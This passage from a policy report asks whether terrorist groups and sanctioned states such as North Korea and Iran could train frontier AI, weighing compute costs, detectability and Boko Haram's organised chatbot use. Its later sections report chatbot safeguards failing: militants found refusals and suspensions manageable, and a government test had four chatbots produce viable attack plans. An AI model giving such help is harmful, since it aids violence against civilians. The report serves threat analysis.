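Better chips and training methods keep lowering the cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, so hardware alone would make *k* 1.49. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing a language model needs about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Together these make *k* about 4.2. The examples that Pilz and colleagues collected give similar values. The tenfold fall in two years for GPT-3 works out to a factor of 3.2 a year, and the 200-fold fall in four years for the image classifier works out to 3.8.

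| Assumptions | *X* | *B* | *k* | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | $1 billion | $10 million | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Middle of Patel's range for the cost | $4 billion | $10 million | 3 | 5.5 years |
| 5% of the Islamic State's best year | $1 billion | $95 million | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Al-Qaida's uranium budget | $1 billion | $1.5 million | 3 | 5.9 years |
| Better chips and better methods | $1 billion | $10 million | 4.2 | 3.2 years |
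| Better chips only | $1 billion | $10 million | 1.49 | 11.5 years |

Because of the logarithm, large errors in the cost or the budget change the wait only modestly. When *k* is 3, a budget ten times larger or a cost ten times smaller shortens the wait by about two years. Paying for a full programme of experiments, which can cost up to ten times as much as the final run, lengthens it by up to the same amount. The rate at which costs fall matters more, and it depends on what the group knows. A group that never learned the newer methods would benefit only from better chips and would be in the last row.

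Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. That rate is not a value of *k*, because they measured what users pay to run a finished model. Putting 13 into the formula would wrongly cut the first example's wait from 4.2 years to 1.8. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a science test with OpenAI's o3. Under 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent, but that price does not include what OpenAI spent on training the model. The fall also slows to 4.7-fold a year once two years have passed since a model first reached the score.

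Cheaper use still matters to violent groups, because it lets them do more with models that other people have made.

If *k* is 3 and the cost of leading training runs keeps growing 3.5-fold each year, a group on a fixed budget would fall about six months further behind the best models every year. Today, $10 million would train a model roughly as good as the best of two years ago, because a frontier run then cost about $80 million and the price of matching it has since fallen ninefold. In 4.2 years, the same budget would match the best model of 2026, which by then would be 4.2 years old. If leading companies stopped increasing their spending, the gap would eventually stop growing, but it would not close.

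### Whether AI could replace the missing staff

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

The amount of code a company ships is a poor measure of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it unusual access to internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that AI abilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks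 AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed on whether AI speeds up AI development. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That percentage does not measure how much human work was left, since steering a change may take a minute or a day. The next month, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities.

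These findings come from companies with thousands of skilled people and enormous numbers of chips. They show that AI speeds up a strong research organisation, but a violent group lacks such an organisation and would need AI to substitute for one. If AI doubled everyone's output, a group with five engineers would have the equivalent of ten, while a company with 1,000 would have the equivalent of 2,000.

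Tests of individual tasks are closer to the group's situation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that models complete with a 50% success rate. For tasks with checkable answers, that length is now up to 27 hours for public models and doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. A group with one competent programmer could therefore give models a lot of the engineering that once needed a team.

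Models did worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved their models most in coding and mathematics, where software can automatically check answers and reward correct ones, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is good.

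Violent groups have also lacked this kind of judgement. Aum Shinrikyo's leader might have learned from a capable AI model that his product didn't work, but only if he had been willing to accept its assessment.

The shortage of talent may not last, and it is now the part of the capability argument that is weakening fastest. If the task length kept doubling at the present rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, to about seven working weeks. Judgement may improve more slowly, but Kinniment and colleagues also find progress on tasks that are hard to score.

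A shortage of chips would then matter more, because AI staff run on them. In an October 2026 report listed in *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Whoever owned most of the chips would run most of the agents. At the end of 2025, five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

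Know-how would also spread unevenly. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A group could ask an AI model how to train a better one, but the answers might not include the latest methods of the model's maker.

### Scattered and hijacked computers

The forum writer keti supposed that a malicious person could get enough computing power by hijacking other people's machines. Criminals do control large networks of hijacked computers.

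Training is hard to spread across many locations because the chips must keep exchanging results. Each chip calculates corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and all of them need the combined corrections before continuing. Links inside a data centre carry thousands of times more data per second than a home internet connection. A model with a trillion parameters also needs about two trillion bytes of memory for its weights alone, more than a hundred times the working memory of an ordinary home computer. Training needs several times that amount.

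Researchers have reduced the first problem. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately for a while before they combine their results. In a test on a language model, DiLoCo with eight groups worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. The next year, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents.

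Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, some 8,000 times fewer than Grok 4. Other projects have since attempted larger models, but they mostly use data-centre chips whose owners have agreed to take part. These projects show that a developer can divide a training run among several sites, which may matter a good deal to a government or a company, but they are much weaker evidence that a group could train a model on hijacked laptops.

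A million hijacked office computers would need about 16 years of nonstop work to match the Grok 4 run. That generously assumes that each manages a trillion useful operations a second and that they lose no time communicating. Computers with good graphics cards are far faster, but there are fewer of them, and their owners are likely to notice the heat, noise and electricity bills. Machines would also drop out whenever someone switched them off, and security companies and the police hunt for such networks. Hijacked computers might be enough to adapt a small model, but they are not a realistic way to train a frontier model.

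### How visible a large cluster is

Large AI sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, uses satellite images and building permits to track them and estimate their power capacity. Intelligence services have better images and can also intercept communications, question suppliers and follow shipments.

A site that used 100 megawatts would need heavy power lines or its own generators, and cooling equipment large enough to see from above. It would also need tens of thousands of chips that only a few companies design. A violent group would have to conceal all of this during months or years of construction and then throughout the training run. Renting chips avoids construction but involves a cloud company, which knows how many chips a customer is using and wants to be paid through a bank. Chip export rules add another check for buyers in some countries.

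Smaller projects are much harder to notice. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million would rent about 1,100 chips for six months, nearly twice the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power for the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips, or 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1,100 chips would need less than two megawatts, about as much as 1,800 American homes. A building with that demand looks like many other industrial buildings from above, so the power company, the chip supplier or an informer would be more likely to notice it than a satellite analyst.

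Such a cluster could do about one-eightieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Authorities who looked only for very large sites would probably find an attempt to train a frontier model, but could miss an attempt to train the kind of model a rich violent group could afford.

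## How violent groups use AI today

Until 2026, researchers studied violent groups' use of AI mostly by reading propaganda, internet forums and Telegram messages. Most concluded that the groups used AI mainly to make propaganda and attract recruits. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study based on interviews with people who had been inside the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. The title quotes a former commander. The interviewees described trained staff, special units and the use of AI at every stage of military operations.

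If their accounts are right, Boko Haram adopted chatbots quickly and in an organised way, which no one would expect from the capability argument. But the group was using chatbots that companies had already built.

### The interviews

The conflict involving Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network, and a group usually known as JAS.

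HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest summary of the study. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of the two factions, including commanders and fighters. She held about two interviews per person, which would have let her return to earlier answers. She had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but told France 24 in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took "a lot of trust building".

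Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, and France 24 puts the last ones in mid-2025. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. The other accounts probably give the period the interviewees described instead of the interview dates. In the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said that period ran from 2023 to about the middle of 2025. Most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024.

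### Units, trainers and rules

Former members said both factions had set up AI units that worked behind the front line. Each unit had 5 to 20 people, according to ASIS International. The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the units drew trusted members from senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The units put questions to chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and turned the answers into advice for commanders. They also trained other members and managed the accounts and paid subscriptions.

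Several people in each unit knew how to do the work, so a faction would not lose the skill when one of them died or left. The Islamic State's car-bomb workshops had no such backup when their engineers were killed in Mosul.

Much of the know-how came from abroad. Former ISWAP members described repeated visits by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, gave practical lessons and helped online afterwards. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts. The lessons began within roughly a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

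Juelich thinks "similar training has likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State, because the group spreads technical skills across its provinces. This inference is reasonable, but her interviews cover only Nigeria.

Within the factions, only the AI units and commanders of middle rank or above could use the chatbots. Ordinary fighters passed questions up the ranks and received answers the same way. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that the factions have similar rules for phones and the internet, because they rely heavily on coercion and do not trust their foot soldiers. Restricting chatbot access protects secrets but also means that few members learn to use AI well.

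### What the factions used AI for

The factions used AI before, during and after operations. Former members described asking a chatbot for advice on weapons, tactics, logistics and security, and for help working out why an attack had failed. One, quoted by ADF Magazine, compared the chatbot to "a human robot" and said the group used it a lot. Juelich calls it an "operational assistant" in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

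The main benefit seems to have been speed. Members with a technical problem used to wait for contacts in the Islamic State to answer or for a trainer to visit, but with a chatbot they could get an answer at once. Some former members also said AI advice had reduced deaths among their own fighters.

ISWAP's armed drones are the most striking example. Members had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign help, but they told Juelich that they finally got the specific answers they needed from AI. Juelich argues that a group's progress should be judged by what is new to that group, as armed drones were to ISWAP, because a capability that armies have had for years may still make a group much more dangerous.

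The chatbots sometimes invented information, so members said they still had to "supplement with our brain". Some people died in experiments after apparently following AI's instructions, though Juelich could not tell whether the advice was wrong or they had carried it out badly. The chatbots refused some requests and companies suspended some accounts, but former members described these obstacles as manageable.

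They saw a shortage of technical expertise as Boko Haram's main limitation and believed the group could get much more out of AI if more of its people were skilled in using it. Their view supports the capability argument's premise about talent, and they had no obvious reason to favor that argument. If the factions were short of people who could use a chatbot well, they were much further from having people who could train the model behind it.

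### How reliable the interviews are

All of this comes from what former members remember and choose to tell. Some may have exaggerated to interest a researcher, or played down their own actions. They all come from one movement, so several may have repeated the same camp rumour. Because of the rule about access, anyone below the middle ranks would mostly have known about AI second-hand.

Outsiders also can't easily check the claims, because AI companies don't normally publish their records of conversations, and intelligence agencies don't normally publish messages they may have intercepted. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that such interviews are "not perfect" alone but could be very valuable when combined with other information. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own research had begun to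 uncover.

The claims about organisation are more believable than the claims about results. Members of both rival factions described units, trainers and restricted access. A former commander would know whether his faction had an AI unit, but he would find it much harder to know whether AI made an attack go better. The factions were also gaining experience and receiving foreign help, and in the case of the drones, nobody can separate the effects of these from the effect of AI.

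Juelich does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities. According to HSToday, she does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from the study, that several small improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single one could have. Both statements can be true if AI was only one of those improvements.

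### The Islamic State's public guidance

Broekaert and Clarke, who studied the Islamic State's record of innovation, found that the group's 2025 guidance urged supporters to use AI but showed a shallow understanding of the technology.

The organisation was also nervous about AI. In April 2025 one of its media arms, the Qiman Electronic Foundation, published a guide in English and Arabic called "A Guide to AI Tools and Their Dangers". According to BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, the guide expressed deep concern about privacy and the data AI services collect. That concern was sensible, since companies that run chatbots can see what users ask.

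Supporters also argued about whether to use AI at all. Some said it was un-Islamic because developers had trained it on Western voices and faces. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that unofficial media outlets and online supporters generally began using AI for propaganda well before the groups themselves did, although the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan was a partial exception.

In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, also described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication". It cited an article reporting that ISWAP used AI to edit videos and written messages. Yet if Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP had by then been receiving AI training for about two years.

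### How both pictures can be true

Broekaert and Clarke assessed advice to supporters, while Juelich's interviewees described training for commanders. An organisation that publishes a guide online expects its enemies to read it, so it has good reason to leave out its best methods and conceal how much it uses AI. The same Islamic State network could therefore publish a poor guide online and still send competent trainers to Nigeria.

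Using a chatbot also takes little understanding of how it works. Someone with mistaken ideas about AI can still get helpful answers from it. A shallow explanation of AI in an organisation's guide is therefore weak evidence that the organisation uses AI badly. It is stronger evidence that the organisation can't develop AI, because its staff would need to understand AI well to do so.

Researchers' choice of evidence also matters, because propaganda is easy to collect, while a question that a commander types into an AI tool in a camp leaves no public record. Byman, himself a senior analyst in the field, adds that many experts on terrorism and technology made their names studying social media. That background leaves them much better placed to notice AI in a propaganda video than in a workshop.

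The interviewees may also have overstated what their factions achieved. But even if the benefits were small, the units and training could still have existed, and neither would have been visible in propaganda.

Violent groups also differ in how much they use AI. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University who had recently returned from Somalia, told Byman and colleagues that al-Shabaab seemed to be behind the Nigerian factions. Money was probably not the obstacle, since the group's income exceeds $100 million a year. Frequent American air strikes have led it to restrict its members' use of phones and the internet. It is also trying to spread drone skills that some members learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and any organisation finds it hard to absorb two new technologies at once. Meanwhile, the Somali government has used AI-assisted cameras to track vehicles in the capital, which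 has made some of al-Shabaab's attacks harder. Bacon cautioned that she does not know everything the group is doing and that the pressure may yet push it towards AI.

Researchers quoted by DW believe that JNIM, an al-Qaida affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot found Telegram channels devoted to AI where extremists discussed how to use it and shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Small Wars Journal describes research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that the number of documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. Some of that rise may simply reflect the general growth in chatbot use.

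Bacon estimates that AI has made some groups 5% or 10% better at some of what they do, perhaps 20% at most. These figures are an expert's impressions, since nobody has measured the improvement. In May 2026, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* found limited evidence that AI significantly improves what terrorists can do in operations. Juelich's study two months later added a good deal of evidence that one group uses AI in operations, but there is still much less evidence of how much difference it makes.

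Bacon is more curious about groups that do not exist yet. Established groups use AI to improve how they already work, while a new one could organise itself around AI from the start. Nobody knows whether such a group would develop faster.

### Tests of public chatbots

AI companies responded to Juelich's study by saying that their safeguards had improved a great deal since 2024. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its systems are designed to refuse requests connected with violence, and that it disables accounts when it detects misuse. Anthropic described similar safeguards and a team that looks for dangerous activity.

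Two organisations have tested how well public models refuse. One of them, Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies to keep terrorists off their services, gave AI models requests drawn from real terrorism cases. The models refused 57% of the time, according to ASIS International. Using real cases makes the test more realistic than one with invented questions. But a refusal rate counts vague and detailed answers alike, so the models may have given real help less than 43% of the time.

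On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported a test of AI chatbots. According to Juelich, the office's investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks.

The result weakens the companies' reply, because the test took place long after the period Juelich's interviewees described. Safeguards may well have improved since 2024, but they still fail. The test did not measure how much these failures help a violent group. Carrying out a plan that looks viable still takes people, materials and secrecy, and the investigators did not have to supply any of them. To measure how much AI adds, testers would have to compare people who had its help with similar people who did not.

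Both tests examined finished AI products. They show that a group may get expert advice it could not get before, which affects how much harm it can do, but they are not evidence that it could build a model itself.

### Adopting AI and developing it

Boko Haram's record weakens the premise that violent groups plan badly. If the interviewees are right, two factions under military attack chose suitable staff, arranged foreign instruction over about two years, paid for services through contacts abroad and enforced rules about access. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Juelich as saying that they "really institutionalised" AI, which many companies have found difficult.

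Adopting AI takes much less planning than developing it, however. A commander who asks a chatbot a question quickly finds out whether the answer is useful, so leaders do not have to wait years for a result. If the tool disappoints, they can return to their old methods with little lost. Others have also paid for the research already, as they had with the Islamic State's drones.

The table compares what the former members described with what it takes to train a model near the frontier.

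| | Boko Haram's AI units | Training a model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 to 20 in each unit, including bomb-makers and engineers | A large staff with experience of training models |
| Equipment | Laptops and internet access | Tens of thousands of advanced chips |
| Money | Subscriptions | About $1 billion for the final run |
| Source of skill | Visiting trainers and online help | Years of work on earlier models |
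| Time before the first useful result | Minutes | Months or years |
| Cost of failure | A wrong answer, which can still be deadly | Most of the money |

Using a chatbot costs far less than developing advanced AI. Paid accounts commonly cost $20 a month, so one for each member of a 20-person unit would cost $4,800 a year.

The factions' tight control of access would also hinder a research project, because engineers need to share results. The units' members know weapons and military operations, and the visiting trainers taught them to use chatbots, but this experience doesn't include building a model.

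In the published accounts of Juelich's study, former members name only public chatbots and do not mention training or adapting a model. There is also no publicly known case of a violent group training a frontier model. CSIS expects such groups to keep relying on commercial and open tools.

The lack of evidence is a stronger sign that no group has trained a model from scratch than that no group has adapted an existing one. A project near the frontier would be hard to hide, so somebody would probably have noticed it. A group could adapt a small model on rented or ordinary computers and leave almost no trace. Outside researchers missed Boko Haram's AI units for years, and they could easily miss an adapted model too.

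A violent group that runs an open-weight model on its own computer can ask it questions without sending them to a company, which would answer the worry in the Islamic State's guide. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that such models will appeal strongly to violent groups because they are free and can run on fairly simple devices. Its author acknowledges that he has a commercial interest in the subject, as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

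One person can already adapt a model to extremist material. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion weights, on more than three years of posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. The model then wrote convincing posts in the same style. Kilcher was not a member of a violent group, but a group with one competent programmer could do something similar.

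If investigators found that a group had done so, this would prove it had a programmer, suitable text and some computing power. It might also show that its leaders were willing to pay for technical work without an immediate military use. It would not prove that the group could gather data on the scale of the internet, keep thousands of chips working together or find a better training method. GPT-J's ability to write English came from its original developers, and Kilcher's further training mainly changed what it wrote about and how.

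Better evidence of development would be a model with abilities the original lacked, made by people who could explain how they improved it and do it again. Investigators could also look for a group that hired people with experience training large models, rented hundreds of chips and kept paying for experiments after the first ones failed.

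## States under sanctions as AI developers

The argument that violent groups lack the capability to develop advanced AI rests on weaknesses that most governments do not share. A hostile state has territory, schools, tax revenue and decades to plan, so the argument may not apply to it.

American officials popularized the label "rogue state" in the 1990s for governments such as those of North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, and the next administration brought it back. Critics object that Washington applies it to adversaries but not to friendly governments that break the same rules. Sanctions matter more than the label for AI development, because they largely determine which chips a government can buy.

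### The nuclear precedent

North Korea's nuclear weapons show how long a government under sanctions can keep working on a technical project. The Soviet Union began training North Korean nuclear scientists in 1956 and supplied a research reactor that started up in 1965. North Korea began building a larger reactor around 1980. In the 1990s, the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, provided equipment and designs. The government declared in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and it tested one in October 2006 (Mielnik, 2026, *To nie Claude, a Kim. Korea Północna ma własny ChatGPT*).

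The 2006 test came 41 years after the Soviet reactor started up. North Korea continued its nuclear program through the collapse of the Soviet Union, its main patron, and a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of its people. The United States banned almost all trade with the country for most of that period. The UN Security Council added heavy sanctions after the test, but North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017.

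No violent group has sustained a comparable effort. But North Korea had foreign help when its scientists had the least experience.

Iran's nuclear programme is a less impressive precedent. The United States supplied its first research reactor in 1967, and Khan's network sold it equipment from 1987. Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon, perhaps partly by choice, since American intelligence agencies judged that it stopped organised weapons work in 2003. Its enemies also sabotaged its equipment, killed its scientists and bombed its sites. Decades of planning and a large budget do not guarantee success against opponents determined to prevent it.

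### North Korea's AI work

North Korean researchers have worked on AI since the 1990s. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a study by the non-proliferation specialist Hyuk Kim, lists projects on air pollution, drought, vibration in hydroelectric turbines and correct mask-wearing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Kim also found research on using machine learning in war games. The government founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, according to The Star's *North Korea's AI development raises concerns* (2024), and some North Korean researchers have worked with scholars abroad, including in China.

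In 2024 an official of South Korea's National Intelligence Service, quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, reported signs that North Korea was trying to develop its own generative AI. *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"* (송, 2026) reports that the same service told lawmakers in October 2026 that North Korea had set up a body to direct the development of AI for defence. Intelligence agencies seldom publish the evidence for such statements, but these two are plausible because North Korea has since shown a generative AI system in public.

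Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026) describes Fountain of Wisdom, a chatbot that appeared on North Korean state television on 17 November 2026. Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company built the chatbot, which answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. 38 North, which analysed the footage, thinks the underlying model is more likely to be an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than one made entirely in North Korea. If that is right, the country's showpiece is an adapted model, and a violent group with a few good programmers could do much of the same work.

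Kim Min-jung, who studies technology at South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, said in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) that open-weight models are attractive because they can get past export controls. The controls stop advanced chips at the border, but a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can cross it "in a single file". A developer can then train the model further with a few older chips.

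North Korean researchers can also train small models themselves. In June 2026 a team at the State Academy of Sciences published a paper on a smaller version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The team trained the smaller model on Korean text and built it into a system that reads handwriting. Kim cautions that the paper does not show whether North Korea used OpenAI's weights or how it made the chatbot.

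North Korea's hackers also build on other people's models. The Hacker News' *Kimsuky Builds Offline AI Stack to Boost Phishing and Automate Malware Development* (2026) reports that the South Korean security company Genians found the espionage group Kimsuky running AI on its own servers. Genians found no evidence that the group had trained a model.

This may be all the government wants for now. A researcher at Kim Il Sung University, quoted by The Korea Times (2025), said its AI institute was teaching ways to acquire advanced technology and adapt it for domestic use. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* argues that Pyongyang sees AI as a tool for national development and is not racing to make a breakthrough model. North Korea's lack of large AI projects is therefore only partial evidence that it is unable to build them.

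### Programmers and stolen money

North Korea selects children who are good at mathematics and sends them to special schools, then to its best universities. NK Insider reports that students from two of these universities took the top four places in a 2023 contest run by the American company HackerEarth. Some graduates work on nuclear weapons, and others take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that such remote workers earned the government $250 million to $600 million a year.

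A programmer who graduated from one of these universities and later defected told NK Insider that North Koreans "have the talent and can develop it", but expected trouble with international exchange, internet access and powerful hardware. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* that most North Koreans can use only a closed national network. Winning a programming contest takes real ability but provides no practice in keeping thousands of chips working together for months.

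Money is less of a problem for North Korea than it was. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, counts about 100 thefts since 2017, with $7.4 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen in 2026. On 29 October that year, hackers took $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Martin's (2026) *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* reports that TRM Labs and another tracing company, Chainalysis, both had high confidence that North Koreans were responsible.

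North Korea cannot spend all of this. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reports that Tether and Circle, two companies that issue digital dollars, froze a total of more than $2.3 billion of the Binance money. But TRM Labs found that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that nobody can freeze, more than twice the rough cost of a frontier training run. Spending on AI would have to compete with spending on nuclear weapons and missiles, which took much of the proceeds of earlier thefts, according to a UN estimate in The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*.

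### Iran before and after the war

Iran has a stronger scientific base. It has about 90 million people and several respected engineering universities, and the US government estimates that it earned more than $40 billion a year from oil in 2023 and 2024. Ali Khamenei, then its supreme leader, said in 2021 that it should become one of the top ten countries in AI. In March 2025 officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which they said would work even if Iran lost its connection to the internet.

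Iranian researchers have also relied on foreign models. A team at the University of Tehran made PersianMind, released in 2024, by training Meta's open-weight Llama 2 further on Persian text. PersianMind is good evidence that Iran can adapt models, and the team worked openly and published a paper about it.

Iran has run energy-intensive computing under sanctions before. The company Elliptic estimated in 2021 that about 4.5% of the world's bitcoin mining took place there. Mining machines can't train AI, however, and they can run separately in small sheds rather than together in a data center. Since 2021, power shortages have repeatedly caused blackouts in Iranian cities.

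War has made a large Iranian AI project less likely. In June 2025 Israel killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. A second, larger war with both countries began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled American targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A data centre large enough for a frontier training run could not survive such a campaign. Iran also has to pay for repairs and rearmament, and its engineers have more reason to emigrate.

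The war may have made Iran's leaders want military AI more, but it did not give them the means to train a frontier model.

### Help from Russia and China

A powerful ally could help a sanctioned state develop AI, as the Soviet Union helped North Korea with its nuclear programme. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. The treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 includes cooperation on AI.

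North Korea's publicly known AI contacts with Russia and China are modest. In October 2026, the North Korean and Russian education chiefs agreed to more exchanges in AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*). That month, a North Korean film delegation toured a Chinese company that makes short AI videos (Hou, 2026, *North Korean film delegation tours Chinese company known for AI videos, agents*). Courses and visits could improve North Korean researchers' skills. There is no public sign that either ally has supplied advanced chips in quantity, and both are short of chips themselves.

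### Which chips they can get

Since December 2017, UN sanctions have forbidden every member state to sell North Korea machinery or electrical equipment, including computers. American rules bar almost all technology sales to North Korea and Iran, and they cover many foreign-made chips because the factories that make them use American technology. Enforcement is imperfect, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

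According to a Human Rights Foundation newsletter, researchers at the institute where Kim Min-jung works studied North Korean university papers and concluded that the country probably has working facial recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking. Most of the hardware dated from 2016 to 2018 or consisted of smuggled second-hand chips.

One of the best AI chips of those years was Nvidia's V100, which can do about 125 trillion operations a second, roughly an eighth of an H100's speed. The table shows how long different collections of chips would take to repeat the training of Grok 4 if they ran without interruption at 35% of their top speed. The numbers of chips are illustrative, because outsiders do not know how many North Korea or Iran has.

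| Chips | Time to repeat the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 V100s | About 360 years |
| 10,000 V100s | About 36 years |
| 2,048 H100s | About 22 years |
| 10,000 H100s | About 4.6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | About 5.5 months |

Old chips can still produce a useful model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips, and 1,000 of them could repeat that training in about three months. North Korea may be able to train a model from scratch that matches the best of 2020, but it has little reason to, since it can download a far better one.

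Smuggling is the main uncertainty. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a tenth of that, or 14,000 chips, North Korea would be near the fourth row of the table. But smugglers sell to China because it has a huge electronics trade, many buyers and companies ready to install the chips. A large shipment to North Korea would be more conspicuous, and the seller would risk much heavier penalties.

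A government can also rent chips in another country. Hyuk Kim warned in the 38 North study that North Koreans might evade sanctions by using foreign cloud services, and urged cloud providers to check their customers more carefully. Small rentals through a front company would be the hardest to notice.

The American rule on large rentals of computing power, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets China. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule affects North Korea and Iran only indirectly, because older sanctions already forbid American companies to sell them such services. Data centres that have to examine their large Chinese customers are more likely to discover a North Korean buyer behind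 one of them. Chinese companies with less computing power will also have less to share with either country.

### What Chinese developers' progress implies

China's AI companies are the best evidence that a country can get close to the frontier despite export controls. By Raschka's measure, the leading Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December. Such results have encouraged North Korea's supporters. The Korea Times reports that a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan wrote in February 2025 that China had matched ChatGPT without advanced semiconductors.

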